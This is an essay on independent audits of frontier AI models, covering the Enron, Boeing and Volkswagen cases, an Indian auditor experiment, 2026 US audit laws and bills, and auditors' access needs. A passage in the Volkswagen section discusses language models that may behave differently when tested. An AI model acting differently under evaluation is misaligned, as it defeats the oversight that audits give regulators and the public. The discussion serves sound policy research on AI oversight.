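The energy company Enron was the seventh-largest listed company in the United States when it went bankrupt on 2 December 2001. It had kept billions of dollars of business off its books, partly through partnerships that its chief financial officer ran. An internal investigation found that such transactions had inflated its reported earnings by almost $1 billion in about a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Internal Report Cites Extensive Abuse at Enron*. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had approved the accounts.

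Andersen, Enron's auditor, had both access and expertise. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002) describes what Enron called "an integrated audit". Andersen audited the accounts, did internal auditing for management and helped design Enron's most complex transactions. It earned $5.7 million for advice on two groups of partnerships, LJM and Chewco, and then audited the results. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting.

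People at Andersen had many misgivings about Enron's accounting, but Enron's directors said the firm never told them. In March 2001, at Enron's request, Andersen removed Carl Bass, a senior partner, from his role overseeing the Enron work. Enron's audit committee was supposed to supervise Andersen, but none of the members interviewed had ever telephoned the firm. Robert Jaedicke, who had chaired the committee for more than ten years, told a senator he had never known an auditor to admit being too close to management. "They would not last very long if they did that," he said.

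Enron's auditor knew enough to object but had strong reasons not to. Raji and colleagues suspected that access may help only when the auditor is also independent, and Enron is a clear example.

The profession's own checks on auditors had not prevented this. Accounting firms reviewed one another's work, and a Public Oversight Board, which the profession had set up in 1977, monitored the profession until the board's members voted to disband in January 2002. Shaun O'Malley, a former chairman of Price Waterhouse, told senators that the system was "extensive, Byzantine, and insufficient". The Senate Banking Committee's *Public Company Accounting Reform and Investor Protection Act of 2002* (2002) sets out the replacement, which became the PCAOB. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) would appoint five full-time members, only two of them with a background in accountancy. The board would write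 auditing standards, inspect the largest firms every year and the others at least every three years, and punish violations. Auditors of listed companies would have to register with the board, a requirement the committee called "the linchpin of the Board's authority".

Congress passed the reform that July as the Sarbanes–Oxley Act. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Auditing and Its Regulators*, the Act also barred auditors from selling certain kinds of consulting to the companies they audit and required audit partners to rotate at least every five years.

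Anderljung and colleagues drew wider lessons from Enron than Raji and colleagues did. They blame the auditor's dependence on its client, formulaic auditing standards, and an oversight committee that lacked expertise and resources. The ASPIRE criteria cover all three problems. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which Congress passed after Enron, left companies paying their own auditors, so a central fund for AI audits would go further than that law did.

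The PCAOB also depends on political support. An attempt in Congress to abolish it failed in 2025. That December, its members voted to cut the 2026 budget by 9.4%, to $362.1 million, and the chair's salary by 52% (Soyoung Ho, *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move*, 2025). The SEC has since replaced most of the board and chosen a retired auditor from EY, one of the largest accounting firms, as its chair (JD Supra, *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*). An AI board modeled on the PCAOB would be open to the same pressure, and the companies it affected would be among the richest in the world.

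### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists five causes identified by a congressional investigation: commercial pressure from Airbus's new A320neo, faulty design assumptions, a culture of concealment, conflicts of interest in the certification work, and Boeing's influence over its own oversight. Boeing had hidden the existence of MCAS, a flight-control program, from pilots. Democratic staff wrote the investigation's report, and Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", as Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* notes.

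The FAA had gradually handed much of the checking to Boeing. Brundage and colleagues report that the company certified 96% of the aircraft's parts itself, through employees who were supposed to represent the FAA. In internal surveys, 39% said they perceived "undue pressure" from management, and 29% feared consequences if they reported safety concerns. Managers often overruled the technical experts who objected.

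Anderljung and colleagues conclude from the Boeing crashes, where certification was rushed to keep up with delivery schedules, that outside testers need enough time, and they set a minimum of six months. Brundage and colleagues conclude that nobody should certify their own work under commercial pressure and that regulators need enough expertise to question what a company tells them. The lessons Brundage and colleagues draw fit the evidence better. Another six months would not necessarily have exposed the information Boeing was withholding, nor would it have made employees less afraid of their managers. Congress's 2020 reforms limited self-certification of safety-critical systems and strengthened protection for whistleblowers.

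Outside assessors of AI systems rarely get more than a few weeks, and often get only days, according to Brundage and colleagues. More time would help, but not much if assessors see only what the developer chooses to show them.

Anderljung and colleagues argue that scrutiny should rise with risk, as in aviation, where changes to an existing aircraft receive less scrutiny than a new design. The 737 MAX also complicates this example. According to the House Transportation Committee's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020), the FAA approved it through an amended certificate, as the 12th derivative of the original 737. The principle still holds if the amount of scrutiny depends on what has changed, and if someone other than the developer judges what has changed. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI already has criteria for when one model counts as "similarly safe" to another.

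### Volkswagen and predictable tests

Volkswagen designed cars that met emissions standards only while regulators were testing them. The official test followed a fixed routine in a laboratory, so the cars' software could recognise it and turn the pollution controls up. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on the road. The regulators had measured the cars' laboratory emissions accurately, but those results did not reflect emissions in normal driving.

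Anderljung and colleagues use the case to argue that auditors need a searching attitude. Raji and colleagues cite a milder example of the problem, a study of 205 English hospitals in which patients rated the wards cleaner during inspection periods.

Behavior that changes under test is harder to detect in an AI model than it was in Volkswagen's cars. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the deceptive software on purpose, so an investigator could look for the code and the people responsible. A language model may learn to behave differently under test without anyone intending it, and the developer may not know. Road testing also has no exact equivalent for AI, because only the developer can see most of what a closed model does in ordinary use.

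### How reports of harm direct inspectors

No agency can examine every medicine or flight, so American regulators use reports of harm to decide what to investigate. Patients, carers and health workers can report to the FDA's Adverse Event Reporting System when someone becomes ill after taking a drug. A team from several disciplines, sometimes with help from machine learning, assesses the reports. The FDA may then order further studies, change the drug's label or reconsider its approval. The Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System works similarly for vaccines.

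In aviation, companies must report accidents and major incidents, and pilots and others can report lesser problems to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The FAA also runs a hotline for its employees and for the people and companies it certifies, and its audit office decides whether to refer each tip for investigation. Reports of near-misses are especially useful because, as Brundage and colleagues note, near-misses often give early warning of a failure that will eventually kill people.

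A single report proves little, since people fall ill after taking a drug for many unrelated reasons. Reports alone also can't give a rate of harm, because people who felt fine seldom write in. Still, complaints can help inspectors decide where to look. In one study that Raji and colleagues cite, complaints about nursing homes predicted how the homes performed at later inspections. For vaccines, they cite weaker evidence, a 2004 review by David and Mark Geier. The Geiers also misread reports in the vaccine database as evidence that vaccines cause autism, a claim that later research has rejected.

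Reporting is also uneven. Residents of low-income and minority neighbourhoods were less likely to complain to city hotlines about street conditions. Researchers found similar biases in complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, although an earlier study had found that minority neighbourhoods complained to it more, if anything. The direction of the bias seems to vary, so a regulator would have to measure it in each system. None of these studies covered drugs, vaccines or aircraft, where an alarming news report can prompt a burst of complaints and a mild side effect may go unreported.

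Public signals can divert inspectors' time from safety hazards. A study of restaurant hygiene notices found that inspectors spent a disproportionate share of their time settling whether the notices were accurate.

Reports are most reliable when they come from someone with good information. Taxpayers declare their income far more honestly when a bank or employer reports it too. Companies that build products on foundation models may be able to play the bank's role, because they keep records of what the model did. Volunteers already run an AI Incident Database, and Brundage and colleagues checked their list of risks against its latest 300 entries. They describe the links between such reporting and auditing as limited so far.

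### Where the comparison breaks down

AI has no equivalent of the accounting rules that auditors use to judge financial statements. Brundage and colleagues suggest treating a system card, the safety report that a developer publishes with a model, as the equivalent of a financial statement. But they also find that system cards vary widely and often leave out how the tests worked. An auditor could confirm every sentence of a card that contains almost no information. Brundage and colleagues write that verification has limited value if a company claims only that it "thought about safety". They therefore propose that auditors also apply outside standards, which would require much more judgment than accountants usually need.

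A financial audit also covers a year that has ended, so nothing the company does afterward can change what it earned. People who read an AI audit want to know whether the model they will use next month is safe, but the developer may alter it before then. To address this, Brundage and colleagues draw on safety engineering, which manages risk throughout the life of a system such as a nuclear plant. They mention an early tool, stampr-AI, that checks a model's "fingerprint" through its public interface. Such a tool can show that a model has changed, but someone still has to assess whether it has become more dangerous.

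There are also very few companies to audit. The PCAOB's yearly inspections were designed for accounting firms with more than 100 listed clients, while an auditor of frontier models might have three or four. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, a German payments company, as warnings of what happens when auditors get most of their revenue from a few large clients. This overstates how much Andersen, Enron's auditor, depended on Enron. Enron was among Andersen's largest clients, but its $52 million in fees was less than 1% of the firm's worldwide revenue of about $9 billion. The pressure must have come mainly through the partners whose own careers depended on Enron. An AI auditor with four clients would be considerably more dependent than Andersen was, because losing one might force it to close.

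Wirecard collapsed in 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion on its books probably did not exist. Its auditor, EY, had approved its accounts for years. Brundage and colleagues conclude that audits have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud like this. They think AI auditors should either state that they are not looking for certain kinds of deception or get unusually deep access and the time to use it.

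Both scandals surprised people who thought that an audit ruled out fraud. Accountants promise only reasonable assurance, and Brundage and colleagues call the difference between that promise and the public's belief an "expectations gap". Lee Seidler, who had helped to lead a 1978 review of auditors' duties, told the Senate Banking Committee that users' expectations were reasonable, that auditors had failed to meet them, and that nothing had improved in the 24 years since the review. The assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose are meant to make AI audit reports clearer, which will help if the public has misunderstood what an audit promises. If Seidler was right, auditors have to do more. Accountants have long stated the limits of their opinions in every report without closing the gap, so assurance levels alone are unlikely to close it for AI.

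The hardest difference is that accountants know the usual ways in which accounts go wrong, such as invented sales and hidden debts, while nobody has a comparable list for a new model. To look for unknown faults, Brundage and colleagues turn to penetration testing, in which a company hires experts to attack its computer systems as a criminal would. The testers combine small weaknesses in ways that no checklist foresees. A quick break-in shows that the defences are poor, but a failed attempt doesn't show that they would stop a government with more time and money. An auditor who uses this method can therefore report faults with confidence, but can say much less about a model in which they found none.

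### Different lessons from different industries

These objections apply most strongly to an AI audit modelled on accounting alone. Brundage and colleagues reply that nobody has to copy a single industry. They take the handling of confidential evidence and conflicts of interest from finance, the study of whole organisations from safety engineering, and repeated checks by separate parties from food safety. They say that none of these fields is a "gold standard".

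Consumer product testing shows that demand can create competent testers, which is one answer to the shortage of auditors. Underwriters Laboratories, an independent testing organisation, puts its mark on 22 billion products a year, and new laboratories keep opening to test new kinds of product. However, Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that full participation has often required a legal mandate. Companies might pay for testing that also covers their competitors, because one company's failure can damage trust in the whole industry. After a Chinese producer sold baby formula contaminated with melamine in 2008, thousands of babies went to hospital, and consumers distrusted Chinese milk in general for at least a decade.

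The 737 MAX is a warning against self-certification. Yet the EU lets manufacturers certify the safety of many products themselves, and Brundage and colleagues count this as a success. The two cases are compatible because EU manufacturers must keep their test records and are legally responsible for harm, and an accredited outsider must examine high-risk products. By that reasoning, frontier models belong with the high-risk products.

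This mixture of practices suits AI better than accounting does, but nobody has tried all of it together. Each practice also had support in its own field that AI lacks. Food inspectors, for example, rely on more than a century of research into what makes people ill. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that test models or certify products, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, which grew out of Underwriters Laboratories. They know the work well, and their employers would gain if auditing spread.

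## Who should choose and pay the auditor

Organisations that audit for a living need clients, and in AI the client has nearly always been the company being audited. Raji and colleagues want the company neither to choose nor to pay its auditor, while Anderljung and colleagues ask only that it give up some control over both decisions. In practice, the company usually still chooses and pays the auditor, which some laws allow, including the EU's Digital Services Act.

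Who chooses the auditor probably matters more than who pays. People who go to court may have to pay a fee, but they can't pick the judge, so the judge has no reason to please them. An auditor that a regulator assigns is in much the same position, even if the developer pays the bill. But if the developer can pick any auditor from a list, the auditor has a reason to please the developer so that it gets picked again next year, even if a public fund pays.

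### When leniency pays

A small model shows how these pressures work. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented.

Suppose an auditor has found a serious fault. It can report the fault and risk losing the client, or leave it out and risk getting caught. If it cares only about money, a lenient report pays when:

> chance of losing the client × value of the client > chance of getting caught × penalty

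Suppose an auditor finds a fault, and the client is worth $20 million to the auditor over the coming years. If reporting the fault carries a 30% chance of losing the client, it costs the auditor $6 million on average. If leaving the fault out carries a 5% chance of getting caught, and the penalty is $10 million in fines and lost business, it costs $0.5 million on average. The auditor is therefore $5.5 million better off, on average, leaving the fault out.

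If a central fund assigns audits regardless of what auditors find, an auditor can't lose a client over its findings. With the $6 million no longer at stake, even a small penalty for dishonesty makes honest reporting the better choice.

But the fund only addresses bias, and an auditor can also be lazy. Suppose thorough testing costs $1 million more than a quick look, the fund pays the same fee for either, and an auditor caught doing poor work loses $10 million. At a 5% chance of getting caught, the quick look saves $1 million and carries an expected penalty of only $0.5 million. If a second team repeats one audit in five and always notices poor work, the chance of getting caught rises to 20% and the expected penalty to $2 million, which makes the thorough audit more profitable.

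Re-checking can't easily replace the fund, though. As long as the developer chooses the auditor, the expected penalty has to exceed $6 million. With a $10 million penalty, the second team would have to repeat more than 60% of all audits. If it repeated only 20%, the penalty would have to be over $30 million, which could bankrupt a small auditor.

In the model, the auditor knows it is being lenient. But Brundage and colleagues point out that bias towards the client can also be unconscious, and fines don't deter people from a bias they haven't noticed. That is a reason to change who chooses the auditor before raising penalties.

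A client can be worth more to an auditor than its audit fees. Enron, for instance, paid its auditor more for consulting than for auditing. A model developer can also offer early access to its next model, which even an unpaid evaluator could lose. Paying auditors from a central fund would leave this pressure to please the developer in place unless the law also gave auditors a right to access.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

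In the Indian state of Gujarat, many polluting plants must have a private auditor measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution regulator. Each plant used to choose and pay its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, 2013) reports the results of a two-year test of a different arrangement.

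Their sample was 473 plants in and around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They put about half of them, picked at random, under new rules and left the rest with the old system. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent technical teams revisited a random sample of the plants and repeated the measurements.
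- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate, judged by the repeat measurements.

Under the old system, auditors reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit. They reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59%. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Plants also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts among the worst polluters. That is modest compared with the ordinary differences between plants, but it suggests that managers expected the regulator to act on an honest report.

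This trial is the best evidence for taking selection and pay away from the auditee, because the random split rules out the possibility that the honest auditors just had cleaner clients. It is weaker evidence for a central fund alone, because the researchers changed assignment, pay and re-checking together, and no group of plants got only one of the changes. Raji and colleagues summarise the trial as a comparison of who paid the auditor, which leaves out the other two changes. In terms of the model, the researchers removed the penalty for honesty and raised the penalty for leniency at the same time. The re-checking may account for much of the effect.

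The result may also carry over badly to AI, because an auditor's leniency is much harder to prove there. A second team can return to a chimney and repeat the reading, but two teams can disagree about whether a developer's safeguards are adequate without either having done anything wrong.

Gujarat also had enough plants and auditors for a lottery. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the specialised organisations testing frontier AI for safety have perhaps a few hundred full-time staff between them, and the organisations do different things. Apollo Research mainly tests for deception, for example, and SecureBio assesses biological risks. A lottery could easily send the wrong one. A regulator would have to match auditors to the job, and developers could then lobby the regulator over its choice.

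### Garages, suppliers and accounting firms

Raji and colleagues also collect studies from other industries, most of which agree with the Gujarat result. Car owners who can choose their emissions inspector look for a lenient one, and they are significantly less likely to return to a garage that failed their car. Strict garages therefore lose business to lax ones, even when nobody offers a bribe. Raji and colleagues call this a race to the bottom. Researchers have found similar patterns in credit ratings and in audits of supply chains and company accounts.

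A client is worth more to an auditor that also sells it other services, and such auditors seem to be more lenient. Garages with more to sell to a car's owner were more likely to pass cars that broke the emissions standard. Murphy and Sandino (2009) found that executive pay consultants recommended higher salaries for chief executives when the consultants also offered other services.

Causholli and colleagues found in 2014 that accounting firms did worse audits for clients that had shown an interest in buying other services later, even before the firms had made those sales. A rule that bans only current consulting contracts would not address an auditor's hope of winning one next year, so an AI rule should also ban them for some period after the audit.

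One study found that the chance to sell other services could lower the quality of legally required audits, but had no effect on the quality of independent expert reports for takeover targets. The same chance could also lower the fee. A surprisingly cheap AI audit might therefore be a sign that the auditor expects to earn its money from other services.

Familiarity with the client is another problem, even without a sales motive. In an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, inspectors were more lenient at places they had inspected before. Credit-rating teams were less accurate when they dealt with the client directly.

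The evidence that rotating auditors helps is weaker than the evidence for the problem it is meant to fix. One study of financial audits found few benefits from changing the partner in charge. It found more corrections of past accounts in the first two years after a change, which suggests that new partners notice things their predecessors missed, but a new partner also knows less about the company. Studies of food-safety inspections describe the same trade-off. Inspectors who visit a plant often may understand it better, but they are also more exposed to social pressure and bribery.

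An AI auditor would need a long time to learn how a developer trains and tests its models, so frequent rotation would be expensive. Changing only the lead partner, as American law requires for company accounts, would achieve less in a very small organisation. Brundage and colleagues put Apollo Research's staff at roughly 15 to 20, so a new lead auditor there would probably work alongside the old one.

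There is also some evidence that checking auditors' work improves audits even when the client still pays. Raji and colleagues cite a study that compared auditors whose work the PCAOB could inspect with auditors, mostly of foreign companies, whose work it was not allowed to inspect. The first group did better audits, but the two groups worked in different countries, so inspection may not explain the whole difference. Still, the study suggests that lawmakers who let developers choose their auditors can get some of the benefit of independent selection by having someone check the auditors' work.

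### Who else could pay

AI assessment organisations are funded by a mix of philanthropy and payments from developers, according to Brundage and colleagues. METR accepts no fees for its evaluations, while some other assessors take payment from OpenAI. Donations remove the pressure to please a client, but a donor can lose interest, and nobody is obliged to replace the money. Taxes are a third source and fund the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that reports over 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding.

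Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives to payment by the auditee, and Raji and colleagues add assignment by a regulator. The table compares them.

| Arrangement | Who would choose the auditor | Who would pay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central fund | The regulator or independent body that runs it | Taxpayers, or developers through fees | A fixed fee gives no reason to be thorough |
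| Industry levy | An industry body or an independent one | All developers | An industry body may go easy on its own members |
| Regulator assignment | The regulator | Possibly still the developer | The regulator needs the expertise to choose well |
| Insurers | The insurer | The insurer, out of premiums | The insurer cares only about losses it covers |
| Business customers | Customers, alone or together | Customers | Each would rather let another customer pay |

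Several of these arrangements can be combined. A levy could raise the money, a central fund could distribute it, and a regulator could assign the auditors.

Brundage and colleagues think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention. An insurer that covers harm from a model will lose money if it underestimates the risk, so it wants an accurate report. But it has no such interest in risks it doesn't insure, and insurers have been asking national governments to rule on exclusions for AI. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to settle these requests quickly. Even a policy that covers AI normally has a maximum payout, and the insurer gains nothing from an accurate estimate of the harm above that amount. Insurers would therefore probably pay for good audits of product faults but not of catastrophic risks.

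Business customers such as hospitals and banks have good reason to ask whether the models they use are reliable, but they too have much less reason to pay for an investigation of models that the developer runs only internally.

Brundage and colleagues say that in some cases even a small levy could pay for a large expansion of auditing, and a rough calculation supports this. A bill now in Congress has a category for developers that have spent at least $10 billion on AI development in three years. If five companies had each spent exactly that, a 1% levy on that spending would raise $500 million over the three years, or about $167 million a year, which is roughly twice the UK institute's funding.

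Brundage and colleagues nevertheless do not yet recommend any of these arrangements. They write that, with few exceptions, evidence on how well the alternatives work is limited, and that it is still unclear which would suit frontier AI best, so they call for research first. In the meantime, they want standard terms of engagement that would stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor.

Their caution makes sense for insurers and customers, where there is very little evidence. Leaving selection with developers while the research goes on is harder to justify, because the evidence against that arrangement is better than the evidence for or against any replacement. A cautious lawmaker could start with the smallest change, which is to let the developer pay but have somebody else choose the auditor.

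### What lawmakers and companies chose in 2026

In 2026, Illinois passed a law requiring audits, six companies promised the White House that they would hire auditors, and members of Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill with two kinds of audit. All three still let the developer choose the auditor. The table has a separate column for each kind of audit in the bill.

| | Illinois law | White House accord | FRONTIER Act: yearly audit | FRONTIER Act: continuing assessment |
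|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Signed in July 2026 | Voluntary | Bill | Bill |
| Companies covered | Over $500 million in revenue in the previous year | Six signatories | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Who chooses | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer, from licensed organisations |
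| Deadline | From 1 January 2028 | Hire by 31 December 2026 | One year after enactment | One year after the first suitable licence |
| Maximum penalty for the developer | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | None | $1 million per violation per day | $1 million per violation per day |

Under the law and the bill, a company that grows large enough later gets 90 days from the date it qualifies, if that is after the general deadline.

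#### Illinois

The Illinois law, SB 315, passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The law firm Latham & Watkins (2026) describes it as modelled substantially on earlier laws in California and New York. The main addition is the audit, which only Illinois requires among the three states, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

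The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers of frontier models to retain a third party each year to audit whether they have met the Act's requirements on safety frameworks and public reporting. A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning.

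To keep the auditor independent, the Act bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other. The developer may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the results. The auditor must also list the people who worked on the audit and disclose any conflicts of interest they have.

The payment rule prevents a bonus for a clean report, but auditors may still fear losing next year's contract if they report problems. The audit provisions contain no rules on rotating auditors, on auditors selling other services to the developers they audit, or on staff moving between developers and auditors. A broad reading of "financial interest" might cover a consulting contract, but the Act does not define the term.

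The penalties also do little to make auditors independent, because they apply only to developers. The Act sets no fine for an auditor that writes a lenient report. A developer that skips its audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The first penalty is at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company the Act covers. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalties, and members of the public can't sue for violations of the Act. An auditor would mainly risk its reputation, and only if someone else found out what it missed.

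From January 2027, Illinois will require large developers to file a yearly disclosure statement and pay a levy to cover their share of the state's costs of administering the Act. The levy does not pay for the auditors.

#### The White House accord

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with the White House in September 2026 that contained four commitments but no dates. Stan reports that in December the companies agreed on deadlines with a government task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. By 31 December, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls.

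The companies have until 31 January 2027 to set minimum internal standards for those controls, so they may hire their auditors a month before anyone has settled what to check. Each company also aims to have an independent board committee meet by that date to review its compliance. Such a committee could have chosen the auditor, which would at least have kept the decision away from the managers whose work is under review, but on this timetable it may not meet until after the company has chosen.

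#### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House on 23 July 2026 with Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and four other members. It went to two committees the same day (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). It had not reached the House floor by mid-September. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on 17 September that none of the AI bills that had cleared committee had reached the floor.

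The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a yearly audit in almost the same words as the Illinois law, including the two rules on financial interests and pay. Auditors would check whether a developer had followed its own safety framework. The bill would cover some companies that the Illinois law misses. For example, it could cover a start-up that has spent billions of its investors' money but has less than $500 million in yearly revenue.

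The more ambitious continuing assessment would require the largest developers to retain an "independent verification organisation" licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Applicants for a licence would have to demonstrate their independence from the AI industry, and regulations would require them to report their sources of funding. The organisation would assess whether the developer's safeguards were adequate and report at least every six months. It would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not withhold it from the government.

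The Under Secretary would have to revoke an auditor's licence if the models it had verified turned out to have inadequate protection against catastrophe. The auditor could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix, which the developer failed to make. In the model, these rules greatly raise the penalty for leniency and protect an auditor who gave bad news.

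The Under Secretary could also order another assessment at any time to reproduce or validate earlier findings. But the bill doesn't require a different organisation to do the second assessment, and an auditor that repeats its own work is unlikely to reveal that it was too lenient the first time.

Another provision, however, would weaken auditors' incentive to be careful. A licensed organisation would be immune from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed. The exception is wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Few organisations might accept the work if they had no protection, since a single claim could ruin them. But with immunity this broad, a careless auditor would mainly have to fear losing its licence, and the government might discover the carelessness only after a disaster.

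The developer would still choose among the licensed organisations, so a strict organisation could keep its licence but lose its clients. The bill would require the head of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending and programmes for Congress, to report every year on the market for verification organisations, including any threats to their independence. These reports would supply some of the evidence that Brundage and colleagues say is missing on how auditors are chosen and paid.

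OpenAI supports parts of the bill, including the mandatory audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that the company had never before backed a federal requirement for outside assessment. Its support is valuable, but OpenAI would still pick its own auditors under this bill, and it might be less supportive if someone else chose them.

The Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte says the bill would create a single national standard for auditing and prevent a patchwork of state rules. Illinois officials can already let developers comply with a federal law instead of the state's, if the federal law requires comparable incident reporting and audits that are at least roughly as strict.

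Either system could take the choice of auditor away from developers with few administrative changes. Illinois already bills developers for the cost of its Act and could add the auditors' fees. The FRONTIER Act would create a list of licensed organisations, and the official who keeps that list could assign one to each developer.

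## What an auditor must be allowed to see

A developer that decides what the auditor may see controls the audit, even if a regulator chooses the auditor and a public fund pays for the work. Raji and colleagues consider lack of access to data and systems the most significant weakness of AI auditing. They reject trade secrecy as a reason to deny access, since every scheme they compared gives auditors some privileged access.

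In eight of the 13 schemes, auditors visit the premises, and most of these auditors also read records or interview people. In three more, they work mainly from documents and data. For toys and telecoms equipment, a laboratory just tests the product, which is the closest parallel to testing a chatbot through its public interface. This works for toys because the toy tested is the same as the toy sold and the laboratory knows which hazards to look for, but neither condition reliably holds for a language model.

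### When the company controls the view

Outsiders who test a system without permission take legal risks. Facebook and Instagram threatened researchers, as described earlier, and Clearview AI subpoenaed civil-society groups. American researchers also worried that companies could use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law, against people who collected data from their websites. The academic Christian Sandvig and the journalist Julia Angwin joined the American Civil Liberties Union in campaigning against this use of the law. The Supreme Court narrowed the Act in 2021, in *Van Buren v. United States*, but a company can still sue a tester for breach of contract or close the tester's account.

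Companies can also obstruct testers with paywalls, restrictive terms of service, or a product with no clear points to test. Fair-housing groups and others had to demand access to Facebook's advertising system as part of a legal settlement. Social scientists tried to cooperate with Facebook, which one of them called "the most frustrating thing I've been involved in". They got their data late and incomplete, with no guide to what the entries meant.

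Auditors whom a company invites in may still have a limited view. Raji and colleagues cite an analysis of PricewaterhouseCoopers factory audits that missed several major violations. The analyst partly blamed factory managers for screening the information and interviews available to the auditors. An AI developer could do the same by choosing which engineers auditors meet or which logs they read.

Surprise visits make such screening harder. One study found that unannounced inspections of nursing homes gave better information about the quality of care, although announced ones may be better at finding organisational problems. An AI auditor could combine the two by arranging interviews in advance about how the company decides to release a model, then picking its own sample of logs without warning and testing the public service from accounts the developer can't identify.

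### Nine kinds of access

The ASPIRE paper lists in an appendix the access that outside examiners need, and refers readers to earlier work by Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager, two of its co-authors. Their 2023 paper, *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, examines what researchers need to study closed models and proposes a research interface with more functions than ordinary customers get.

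The table lists the nine kinds. Anderljung and colleagues suggest some of the precautions in its last column, and the others apply the same approach.

| Kind of access | Question it helps to answer | Way to limit exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Automated sampling, with probabilities | How often does the model give a bad answer? | Queries through an interface |
| Fine-tuning | What could the model do after a little more training? | Training on the developer's servers |
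| Base model, without safety training | What could it do if its safeguards failed? | An interface for vetted auditors only |
| Related and earlier models | How quickly are its abilities growing? | Old versions kept available through an interface |
| Model internals | Why does it behave this way? | An interface that returns selected readings |
| Training data | What might it have learned that nobody has tested for? | Descriptions of the sources and how the developer cleaned them |
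| All parts of the finished product | Which part prevents a bad answer? | Separate tests of each part |
| Other organisations' data | What has the model done to people since its release? | Data-sharing agreements that protect privacy |
| Background information | What did the developer's own tests find? | Documents to read on site |

The company described earlier says its chatbot will not help anyone grow a dangerous pathogen. If the chatbot does help once in every 10,000 attempts, an auditor who asks 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it happen. With no bad answers in 1,000 attempts, the auditor can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3 in 1,000. If the public made a million similar requests a day, the chatbot could still give up to about 3,000 dangerous answers daily.

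Access to probabilities makes this easier. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. At each step it gives every possible token a score, called a logit, which it converts into a probability. An auditor who can see these numbers may find that the model refused but had a 2% chance of starting its reply with "Sure". The auditor can also take a particular dangerous answer and calculate how likely the model was to write it, by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens:

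> P(answer) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

This covers only one wording, and a dangerous answer can have thousands, so the auditor still has to sample.

The same probabilities give the model's perplexity, a standard measure of how well it predicts a text. A perplexity of 20 means that, on average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Unusually low perplexity on a set of test questions may mean that the model saw them during training, which would make its test score weaker evidence of its ability.

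An auditor needs fine-tuning access and the base model to test what a chatbot knows when it refuses to answer. If a little extra training makes it give good advice on pathogens, the model already had the knowledge, and a thief who stole the model could probably extract it too. The auditor also needs older and smaller models in the same family to plot how this ability has grown and estimate what the next model will be able to do.

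The auditor can use training data to decide what to test. If the developer removed papers on dangerous viruses but kept laboratory manuals, the auditor should ask the model practical questions. Anderljung and colleagues think that descriptions of the data may be enough to decide what to test. They are cautious about internals, the numbers inside a model as it runs, because methods for interpreting them were at an early stage in 2023.

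The developer may not have all the evidence an auditor needs. To find out whether people use a model to spread disinformation, an auditor needs data from social media companies, and a contract with the developer doesn't give the auditor a right to that data.

### What black-box testing cannot show

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) distinguishes three kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can see only a model's inputs and outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also examine and work with the model's internals. "Outside-the-box" access gives the auditor information about how the developer built, tested and released the model.

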